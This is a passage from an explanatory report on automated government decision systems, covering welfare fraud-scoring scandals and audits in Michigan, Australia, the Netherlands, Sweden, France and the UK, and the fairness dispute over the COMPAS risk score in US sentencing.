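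### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). For almost two years, the program could find a person guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. A fraud finding is more serious than an overpayment finding because fraud requires intent.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records, including for claims up to six years old. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks in which the worker had not earned them. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could by default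 be found to have committed fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the sum, and could take wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own and reversed about 93% of them. It reversed about 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part. These percentages are the shares of fraud findings that were unsupported, not false positive rates, which would require knowing how many honest claimants MiDAS had checked.

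Claimants' lawyers noticed early that administrative judges kept overturning fraud findings on appeal. The agency's managers also had those rulings, and they had the power to return the decisions to staff. They ended fully automatic findings in 2015, under pressure from lawsuits and federal officials. The state auditor criticised the agency in 2016, and a settlement in a federal lawsuit in January 2017 committed it to reviewing old cases. The state reassigned the agency's director that month.

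In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in 2015, claimants sought more than the return of their own money. The state first argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from the day the agency took a person's property, not from the day it sent a notice, which allowed two of the three named claimants to proceed. In 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. Later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million, on top of about $21 million in refunds.

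Michigan settled, as Australia did, before any trial of the facts, and it paid with public money. A separate federal lawsuit also named companies that had worked on MiDAS, but the agency had chosen to let the program make decisions without human involvement.

### Was automation the cause?

Some people blame these scandals on automation. Others think the governments' policies were unlawful or cruel, and that computers only applied them to more people. Imagining each scheme with the same policy but no computer, and then with the computer but a better policy, helps to distinguish these explanations.

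Australia's Robodebt program was easy to understand, and a clerk with a calculator would have reached the same A$6,630. The department ran a manual version in 2015 that also relied on employers' figures when people did not respond. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that the machine did not fail and that people misjudged what it could do. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) traces the scheme to a political culture in which Morrison cast himself as a "welfare cop". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, but only two deal directly with automated decision-making. One calls for a consistent legal framework, with plain explanations and published rules, and the other for a body to audit automated systems. Most of the others concern matters such as legal advice, debt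 recovery and the treatment of benefit recipients.

But automation did more than multiply a bad policy. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which staff would have needed more than 43 years to review at the old rate of about 20,000 a year. The expected savings depended on cutting out the officials who used to ring the employer, and those calls had caught the errors. Without automation, the government would probably have had to choose between a much smaller scheme and one that saved far less. In a case study of Robodebt, Clarke blames poor data-matching and faulty inference as well as weak legal foundations, which seems about right.

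Automation played a smaller role in the Dutch case. A family that the model never flagged could still lose everything if officials suspected its childminding agency. With a proportionate recovery rule, the same model would still have subjected foreign parents to more checks because of their nationality, which is a wrong in itself, but a missing receipt would not have ruined them.

Automation was most to blame in Michigan, where the program drew conclusions about people's intentions that its data could not support. The error rate was 93% without staff involvement and 44% with it, which suggests that staff prevented some errors, though they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud, so restoring human oversight would not have been enough while the agency kept its questionnaire and penalties.

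None of the three cases looks like a responsibility gap. Officials chose averaging, the all-or-nothing rule and the fraud questionnaire, and kept using them after they had evidence of the harm. Even in the self-learning Dutch model, people chose nationality as an input. Oversight failed because the bodies that should have demanded an explanation received false ones, deferred to the agency, or could correct only the case in front of them.

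An algorithm auditor might have quickly spotted Robodebt's use of income averaging, but the Australian government already had legal advice about it in 2015 and went ahead. This affects which reforms are likely to help. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney finds that Australia's changes since Robodebt better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of the risk.

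Inquiries study only failures, so they cannot show whether automated benefit systems go wrong more often than clerks do. Warning signs drawn from them may also be misleading. All three schemes put the burden on people who might never have received the letter, but some systems that never caused a scandal may do the same. Only a study that included those systems could show how well this practice predicts failure.

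## Audits of benefit systems in use

Auditors can test a benefit system while it is in use, even if it has never caused a scandal. Most of the systems they have tested are fraud-scoring models. These models score each claimant on how likely they are to have claimed wrongly, and the agency investigates the people with the highest scores. An official still decides whether to stop a payment, but the investigation itself can burden the claimant.

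### How to test a fraud-scoring model

The best material for an audit is the model itself, along with its code and training data, because the auditor can then run any case through it. A list of real claimants with their scores, personal characteristics and investigation results is also useful. Agencies often refuse to release either, citing privacy or the risk of helping fraudsters.

There are three common tests:

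- **Compare flag rates.** The auditor checks whether the model flags a larger share of women than of men, for example. A difference does not prove unfairness, because one group may make more mistakes on its forms.
- **Compare error rates.** The auditor checks whether honest women are more likely than honest men to be flagged. This requires knowing who was honest, so it depends on the results of investigations.
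- **Vary one trait at a time.** The auditor copies the claimants' records, changes only their gender, and runs the model again. This isolates the effect of gender on the score, but not how often the score is wrong.

Agencies rarely investigate people with low scores, so they do not know how many wrong claims the model misses. They can find out by also investigating a random sample of claimants.

A model can look accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them, or 200, claim wrongly. A model catches 70% of the wrong claims and flags 10% of the honest ones:

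- Wrong claims flagged: 200 × 0.70 = 140
- Honest claims flagged: 9,800 × 0.10 = 980
- Total flagged: 1,120
- Share of flagged people who claimed wrongly: 140 ÷ 1,120 = 12.5%

Seven out of eight people investigated would therefore be honest. The model is still much better than chance, since investigating 1,120 people at random would find only about 22 wrong claims. It makes so many mistakes because honest claimants greatly outnumber the others. If 20% of people claimed wrongly, about 64% of those the same model flagged would have done so.

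### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

*Gekleurde technologie* (2021), a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised Rotterdam's use of algorithms, and the city's executive accepted all its recommendations. The city also defended the model, saying that it only estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect it. The government relayed this reply in answers published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The city's description is accurate, but a high estimate could still lead investigators to search someone's home.

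Journalists from the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later tested the model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) reports that the city gave them the model and its code but refused to release the training data. The city then sent them charts of the data in a web file and accidentally left the real records, without names, in the file's code.

The journalists made two copies of these records, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. They tested the other inputs the same way. The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people with money problems and people who spoke little Dutch. Many of these traits are reasons people need welfare.

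The model was not very accurate either. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. If random checks found 10 wrong claims in every 100, checks chosen by the model would find 15.

Braun and colleagues could not compare error rates because they did not know which groups had claimed benefits wrongly more often. Their records also came from people the city had already investigated, who were not typical of all recipients. They showed that the model treated being a woman as a sign of risk, but could not show how many women it had wrongly flagged.

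Rotterdam had written code to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but told the journalists it had never used the code. The city paused the model in 2021, which it attributed to internal assessments that found bias it could not remove. WIRED, in an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, instead attributed the pause to outside auditors, who found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

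### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers chose a technique that let staff see which inputs had raised an application's score. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public register of algorithms, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

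The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. When they tested it in 2022, it was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality, even though nationality was not an input. Other inputs can correlate with nationality, so leaving it out does not guarantee equal treatment.

How unequal the treatment was depends on the measure. The journalists obtained results for separate groups, which Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives for the original model:

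| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants flagged among those who did not need investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

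To reduce the gap between nationalities, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the opposite among cases that had not needed investigation. This removed most of the gap, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between parents and people without children.

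The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had hoped for fewer investigations. It was barely better than caseworkers at identifying the people who should be investigated.

One likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold for flagging could have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part because the pilot was small.

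The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, the pilot appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the results on bias were inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing on performance, because it analysed figures the city supplied and published its data. But those figures have weaknesses, because the city ran the journalists' tests itself for privacy reasons and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

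Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients, opposed the model from the start. It first heard about the model in late 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that using age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city lacked democratic control over its algorithms, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The worked example supports the last objection, because when fraud is rare, even a good model will mostly flag honest people.

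The city removed age and some other inputs but went ahead with the pilot, so the welfare recipients influenced the system's design but not the decision to use it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed to it because its members feared another scandal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. They therefore had little influence on the design or the decision to use the system until after the pilot.

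In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €535,000. It had projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Amsterdam then returned to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to a biased human process was also a decision. This is a fair criticism of the city, which has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases, but a weak argument for Smart Check, which had similar biases in the pilot and led to more investigations.

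### Sweden and France

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had used a fraud-scoring system since at least 2013. In 2018 ISF, which supervises the agency, found that the system did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the finding and questioned the analysis.

Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years asking Sweden's Social Insurance Agency for records, and it refused nearly every request. The Inspectorate for Social Insurance (ISF) eventually gave them the data behind its 2018 report. The data covered thousands of applicants for an allowance for parents who take time off work. *Amnesty urges Swedish authorities to stop use of discriminatory AI system* (National Technology News) reports that the agency's system disproportionately flagged people born abroad, low earners and people without a university degree.

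Sweden's data protection authority took up the case in June 2025. The welfare agency has since suspended the model, as Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports. ISF had raised the problem years earlier, but the agency kept using risk scores.

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model it uses to score households for bias. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions and found that a low income, unemployment or living in a poor neighbourhood raised a household's score. In October 2024 it joined other organisations in asking France's highest administrative court to end the scoring, which was still in use. They argue that it discriminates against people on low incomes and people with disabilities.

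### The UK department's audit of itself

In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Advances are loans to people waiting for their first payment, and the DWP made 1.4 million of them in 2024–25. When the model flags a request as high risk, an employee decides whether to pay.

An earlier internal analysis became public only after the Public Law Project made a freedom of information request. The Department for Work and Pensions then published its own audit, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which compares how often the model refers each group to staff with how often staff then refuse the advance. The reasoning is that a higher referral rate may be justified if more of the referrals are correct.

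| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the most worrying, because the model referred them far more often but was right about them much less often. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it. It still concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal and kept the model running.

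The department's test is too lenient in two ways. First, the department considered the result for couples good because both figures were below one, but the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. Second, if non-UK nationals are referred at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and referrals are wrong about equally often in both groups, then the share of non-UK nationals wrongly referred is also about 2.3 times as high. That would be a large disparity on Amsterdam's chosen measure.

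The department could not test for differences by race, sex or disability because too few of the people flagged had answered its questions about these characteristics. It also counted a referral as correct whenever an employee refused the advance, so any bias among employees would make the model look more accurate than it was.

The system has safeguards that many others lack. Employees do not see the risk score, and they receive randomly chosen low-risk requests alongside flagged ones without being told which are which. This should reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. The median payment delay for honest people whom the model flagged was one day, a much smaller burden than a home visit, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took.

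In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry. It said in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that classified information had satisfied it that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model. Outsiders cannot check this. A model can also treat nationalities differently without using nationality as an input, as Amsterdam's first model did.

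The gains from the UK model are modest. The department found that high-risk requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a control sample, but this does not show what share of flagged requests were fraudulent. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 6% of the flagged ones would be. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department did not say whether this exceeded the model's cost.

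The advances model was still in use in April 2026. By November, the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department again said that staff would make all the decisions.

### Newer systems that go beyond flagging

Three newer programmes use computers closer to the final decision.

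The US government's WISeR programme began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities, should pay for certain treatments, including nerve-stimulator implants and some knee surgery. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. A licensed clinician must approve any refusal, so the AI can only recommend one.

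Medicare pays the companies a share of what it saves when they prevent spending on care it considers unnecessary. If a company's share were 10%, preventing a $30,000 operation would earn it $3,000. The government adjusts payments for the quality of the companies' work and lets doctors resubmit requests, which should discourage careless refusals. But the clinician who signs a refusal works for a company that gains from it. A useful audit would have independent doctors reassess a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

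In Australia, the National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support such as help with washing and dressing. The government planned to replace much of its planners' judgement with a program that calculates each person's budget from a standard interview about their needs. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported that staff would have no discretion to change the amount. An appeal tribunal could order a new assessment but not set a different budget. The program would in effect make the final decision about money, although a person would conduct the interview.

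The argument for the change is that it would make budgets more consistent. The government has been trying to slow the scheme's growth and would save money if the formula were too strict, although no company earns a commission on smaller budgets. After Robodebt, Australians have reason to want the formula tested before it affects anyone's support. An auditor could change one answer at a time, such as whether a person can use the toilet alone, and check whether the budget changes by a sensible amount.

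Nevada gives its program less power. In 2024 the state agreed to pay Google more than $1 million for a system that reads the transcript of an unemployment appeal hearing and drafts a decision. A human referee reviews the draft before the state issues it, so this system also only makes recommendations that a person must approve. Google's fee does not depend on how appeals are decided, although refusing benefits saves money for the state's unemployment fund, which employers finance.

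Officials hoped to cut the time to write a decision from hours to minutes and reduce a backlog of appeals. Faster decisions would help people without income. But checking a draft against the whole transcript reduces the time saved, and a referee who skips that check may miss an invented fact. Claimants' lawyers warned that such an error could be hard to correct, because courts usually accept the referee's findings of fact. It would help to know how often referees change the drafts, and whether they correct as many errors that hurt claimants as errors that help them.

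### Systems with better records

Some automated systems have done well in audits. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) examined parental benefit, income tax and permits for learner drivers. It found that automation had made the work in all three areas more efficient and effective, though agencies did too little to check the results. The office's later audit, *Social insurance coverage in international mobility*, recommended extending to other benefits an automatic check of whether parents from outside Europe had a legal right to stay in the country. The Social Insurance Agency, whose fraud model failed its supervisor's test, runs both the parental benefit system and this check.

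These systems mostly apply legal conditions, such as holding a residence permit, to people's records. That makes them easier to check than fraud models, which predict something that nobody has yet established about a person, often from other people's habits.

Amsterdam now also uses software to help people get money. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Discharge advice tool* describes a system, in use since July 2025, that selects applications that qualify for local tax relief, while an employee makes the final decision. Another system automatically collects welfare recipients' income data, replacing a paper form that often led to mistakes and stress. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who had opposed Smart Check, suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone wrongly selected by such a system would usually just receive an unnecessary letter.

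## The dispute over risk scores in sentencing

In many US states, judges choosing a sentence can also see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to commit another crime. A wrongly high score may keep a defendant in prison longer, which is a harsher consequence than the investigation a wrongly flagged benefit claimant may face. In 2016, a dispute began over racial bias in the best-known tool, COMPAS, and the central disagreement was about what "fair" means.

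### What COMPAS takes in and reports

Northpointe, a company now called equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help prison and probation staff decide where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how it works. Staff enter information from the offender's criminal file and an interview. The software then assesses the offender's needs, such as housing or drug treatment, and scores three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and violent crime.

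A score of 8 ranks a person against a comparison group and does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe told users that the risk scores depended largely on criminal history, along with a few factors that can change, such as drug use and criminal associates, but it kept the weights secret.

In Wisconsin, a judge may order a report on the defendant's background before sentencing, and corrections staff may attach COMPAS risk scores to it. The prosecution and defence can then argue about what the scores mean. The judge still chooses the sentence, so the tool's delegated role is advisory. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the tool's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing.

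### ProPublica's figures and the company's reply

In May 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to hold in jail until then. The most famous evidence in the debate about sentencing therefore comes from scores used mainly for pretrial detention.

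The reporters matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a sample of matches. They counted someone as reoffending if a new offence led to an arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. For people with two years of records, the results were:

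| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share missed among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share rearrested among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score.

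Northpointe cited the last row in reply, arguing that a flag meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race, so judges had no reason to read it differently for Black and white defendants. Other researchers who examined individual scores also found that equal scores meant roughly equal risk.

Later work found faults in ProPublica's analysis, but correcting them did not remove the gap in error rates. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) reported that ProPublica's two-year dataset mistakenly included too many people who reoffended, which made reoffending look more common than it was. The mistake did not affect the false positive rates, because those rates count only people who did not reoffend.

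ProPublica had also run a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which inferred parts of the COMPAS formula from public data, disputed ProPublica's conclusion about the formula. Its analysis suggested that COMPAS used age in a more complicated way than the regression assumed, and that the score did not necessarily depend on race once this was taken into account. But a formula that does not use race can still produce different error rates for different racial groups, as Amsterdam's welfare model did with nationality.

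### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's finding followed from Northpointe's. For any group and any tool that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool does not flag.

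Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in their base rates:

- **Base rate of 50%.** Of the 500 people who reoffend, the tool flags 300. Since these are 60% of everyone flagged, it must flag 500 people in all, including 200 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 200 ÷ 500 = 40%.
- **Base rate of 30%.** Of the 300 people who reoffend, the tool flags 180. These are again 60% of everyone flagged, so it flags 300 people, including 120 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 120 ÷ 700 = 17%.

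The people the tool flags reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

If a developer lowered the first group's false positive rate to 17% without missing more reoffenders, the tool would wrongly flag about 86 people in that group, and 78% of its flags there would be right, compared with 60% in the second group. A judge would then have reason to take a flag more seriously for members of the first group, which Northpointe's standard is meant to prevent.

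A developer can choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping flagged defendants in both groups equally likely to reoffend, it would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%. At least in some cases, Chouldechova preferred to let that likelihood differ between groups, for example by setting separate cut-offs. But a court that set cut-offs by race would treat two people with the same score differently because one was Black.

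Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for tools that give probabilities. It concerns three conditions: a given probability should be equally accurate in each group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and the average score of people who do not reoffend should also be the same in each group. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting them only if one of those two situations nearly holds.

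The theorem also applies to people who estimate risk. If a court scrapped COMPAS and asked experienced judges to estimate each defendant's chance of reoffending, the same conflict would arise in their estimates.

### What the mathematics leaves open

Neither proof establishes which error matters most. That depends on how a court uses the score. If a high score leads to a longer sentence, a false positive takes away someone's freedom. If it leads to an offer of drug treatment, a false positive may do little harm, and missing someone who needed help may be worse.

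Chouldechova applied two hypothetical sentencing rules to the Broward County data, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania. Under both rules, people with higher risk scores received longer sentences. For most levels of offence, Black defendants would on average have served more time than white defendants, both among those who were rearrested and among those who were not.

Unequal false positive rates are a serious objection to using risk scores to lengthen sentences, but they do not by themselves prove that a tool treats similar people differently. If more members of one group have long criminal records, more of them will score above the cut-off, including some who never reoffend. Whether it is fair to punish them for that record is a moral question that comparing error rates cannot answer.

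The data may also measure the wrong thing, because courts want to know who will commit a crime and researchers usually know only whom the police arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people who reoffend therefore probably appear in the data as if they had not.

Arrest records can misrepresent differences in reoffending when police catch some groups more often than others. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but police arrest 400 of those reoffenders in one and 250 in the other. The recorded reoffending rates would be 40% and 25%, although the true rate in both is 50%. A tool could predict arrests equally well in both places, and so pass Northpointe's test, while wrongly rating people in the first neighbourhood as more likely to reoffend.

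### Comparing COMPAS with people and a simpler formula

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than people with no training in criminal justice. They recruited participants online and gave each one short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants, including age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The majority's prediction was right for about 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. Participants wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, even when the descriptions left out race.

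The company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs to predict risk, when most of these were for assessing needs. It also criticised them for not validating their results on an independent sample. The correction about inputs makes the simple formula's success less surprising, but it gives a court no reason to prefer a secret formula to a public one of similar accuracy.

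In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated Dressel and Farid's comparison with people and got similar results under the same conditions. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get feedback that quickly. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, or asked about less common kinds of reoffending, statistical tools did better than people. Older research cited by Chouldechova also found that statistical predictions tended to be more accurate than professional judgement. How much a score changes a judge's decision is a separate question that requires field studies.

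Neither side's analysis showed COMPAS to be a powerful predictor. If one person reoffended and another did not, COMPAS gave the first a higher risk rating about 64% of the time in ProPublica's analysis and 68% in Northpointe's, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures describe the tool and the defendants of that period, so they can't be assumed to hold for every risk tool now in use.

### Wisconsin allows the scores, with warnings

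Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was, but the prosecutor asked the judge to consider them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

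Loomis argued that using the scores violated his constitutional right to due process. In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected this argument. The court considered three objections.

Loomis said the company's secrecy made it impossible to check whether the score was accurate. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge and could dispute the score. Loomis could also check the 21 listed answers about his criminal history, which included 12 previous arrests. Checking those answers would help a defendant whose record contained a mistake, but not one with a correct record who suspected that COMPAS gave old arrests too much weight.

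Loomis also objected to being sentenced based on how other people had behaved. The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals. It quoted the corrections department's explanation that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest could score medium or high for violence without ever committing a violent offence. The court said this would have raised due process concerns if the score had determined the sentence. But the score was one factor among several, and the court thought more information would help judges tailor a sentence to the individual.

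The third objection was that COMPAS took sex into account. The court replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. ProPublica's data support this point. Broward County did not use the version of COMPAS that Northpointe offered for women, and 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high risk. Loomis had not argued that considering sex violated the separate constitutional right to equal protection, so the court did not decide that question.

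The court then limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

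- the company keeps the method secret;
- the scores describe groups;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers did not intend it for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that someone cannot live safely in the community will often send that person to prison, so a score that judges may use in the first decision is likely to influence the second. The warnings advise caution but don't specify how much a judge should discount a score of 9. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

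The ruling also depended on the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court concluded that the judge "essentially gave it little or no weight". But a judge cannot easily know what they would have decided without a score they have already seen. And if the score made no difference, it is unclear what the trial judge gained from having it. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

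### Canada requires evidence that a tool works

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on assessment tools used for prison decisions, such as setting an inmate's security level and whether to recommend parole, not for sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons, challenged five tools that estimated psychopathy or the risk of reoffending. Developers had created and tested the tools mostly on people who were not Indigenous, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous inmates.

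A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate. The court held, by seven votes to two, that the service had broken this duty. The service had long known of concerns that the tools might be culturally biased, and research was feasible, but it kept using them without checking. The two dissenting judges thought the duty covered facts such as a person's age or criminal record, and required the service only to record test scores correctly.

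The court unanimously rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. There was no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous inmates, so there was no proof that they had led to harsher treatment. The court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), adds that Ewert would still have to bring a separate challenge to overturn any decision about him.

Both courts considered a tool that nobody had validated on the people it was used to assess. Wisconsin's court let judges use the tool with a warning, while Canada's said the prison service should have done the validation research. The Canadian approach is better suited to the problem because a prison service can commission a study, which an inmate or a sentencing judge usually cannot do. But the duty to do that research came from the wording of a particular statute, so courts elsewhere may have no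 similar duty to enforce.

Some US governments have since made their formulas public. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in 2020 whose factors and points anyone can read. The federal prison system also publishes the scoring for PATTERN, a tool that helps determine which prisoners can earn earlier release. Publishing the formulas addresses Loomis's complaint about secrecy better than a warning does, but it does not resolve the conflict between fairness measures. Reviews for the US Justice Department found that PATTERN overestimated the risk of reoffending for some minority groups.

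### Malaysia's sentencing recommendations

Malaysian courts have gone further, with a system that recommends the sentence itself. A magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used it in February 2020. The courts of Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak had developed it with Sarawak Information Systems, a state-owned company. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported that the system initially covered drug possession and rape.

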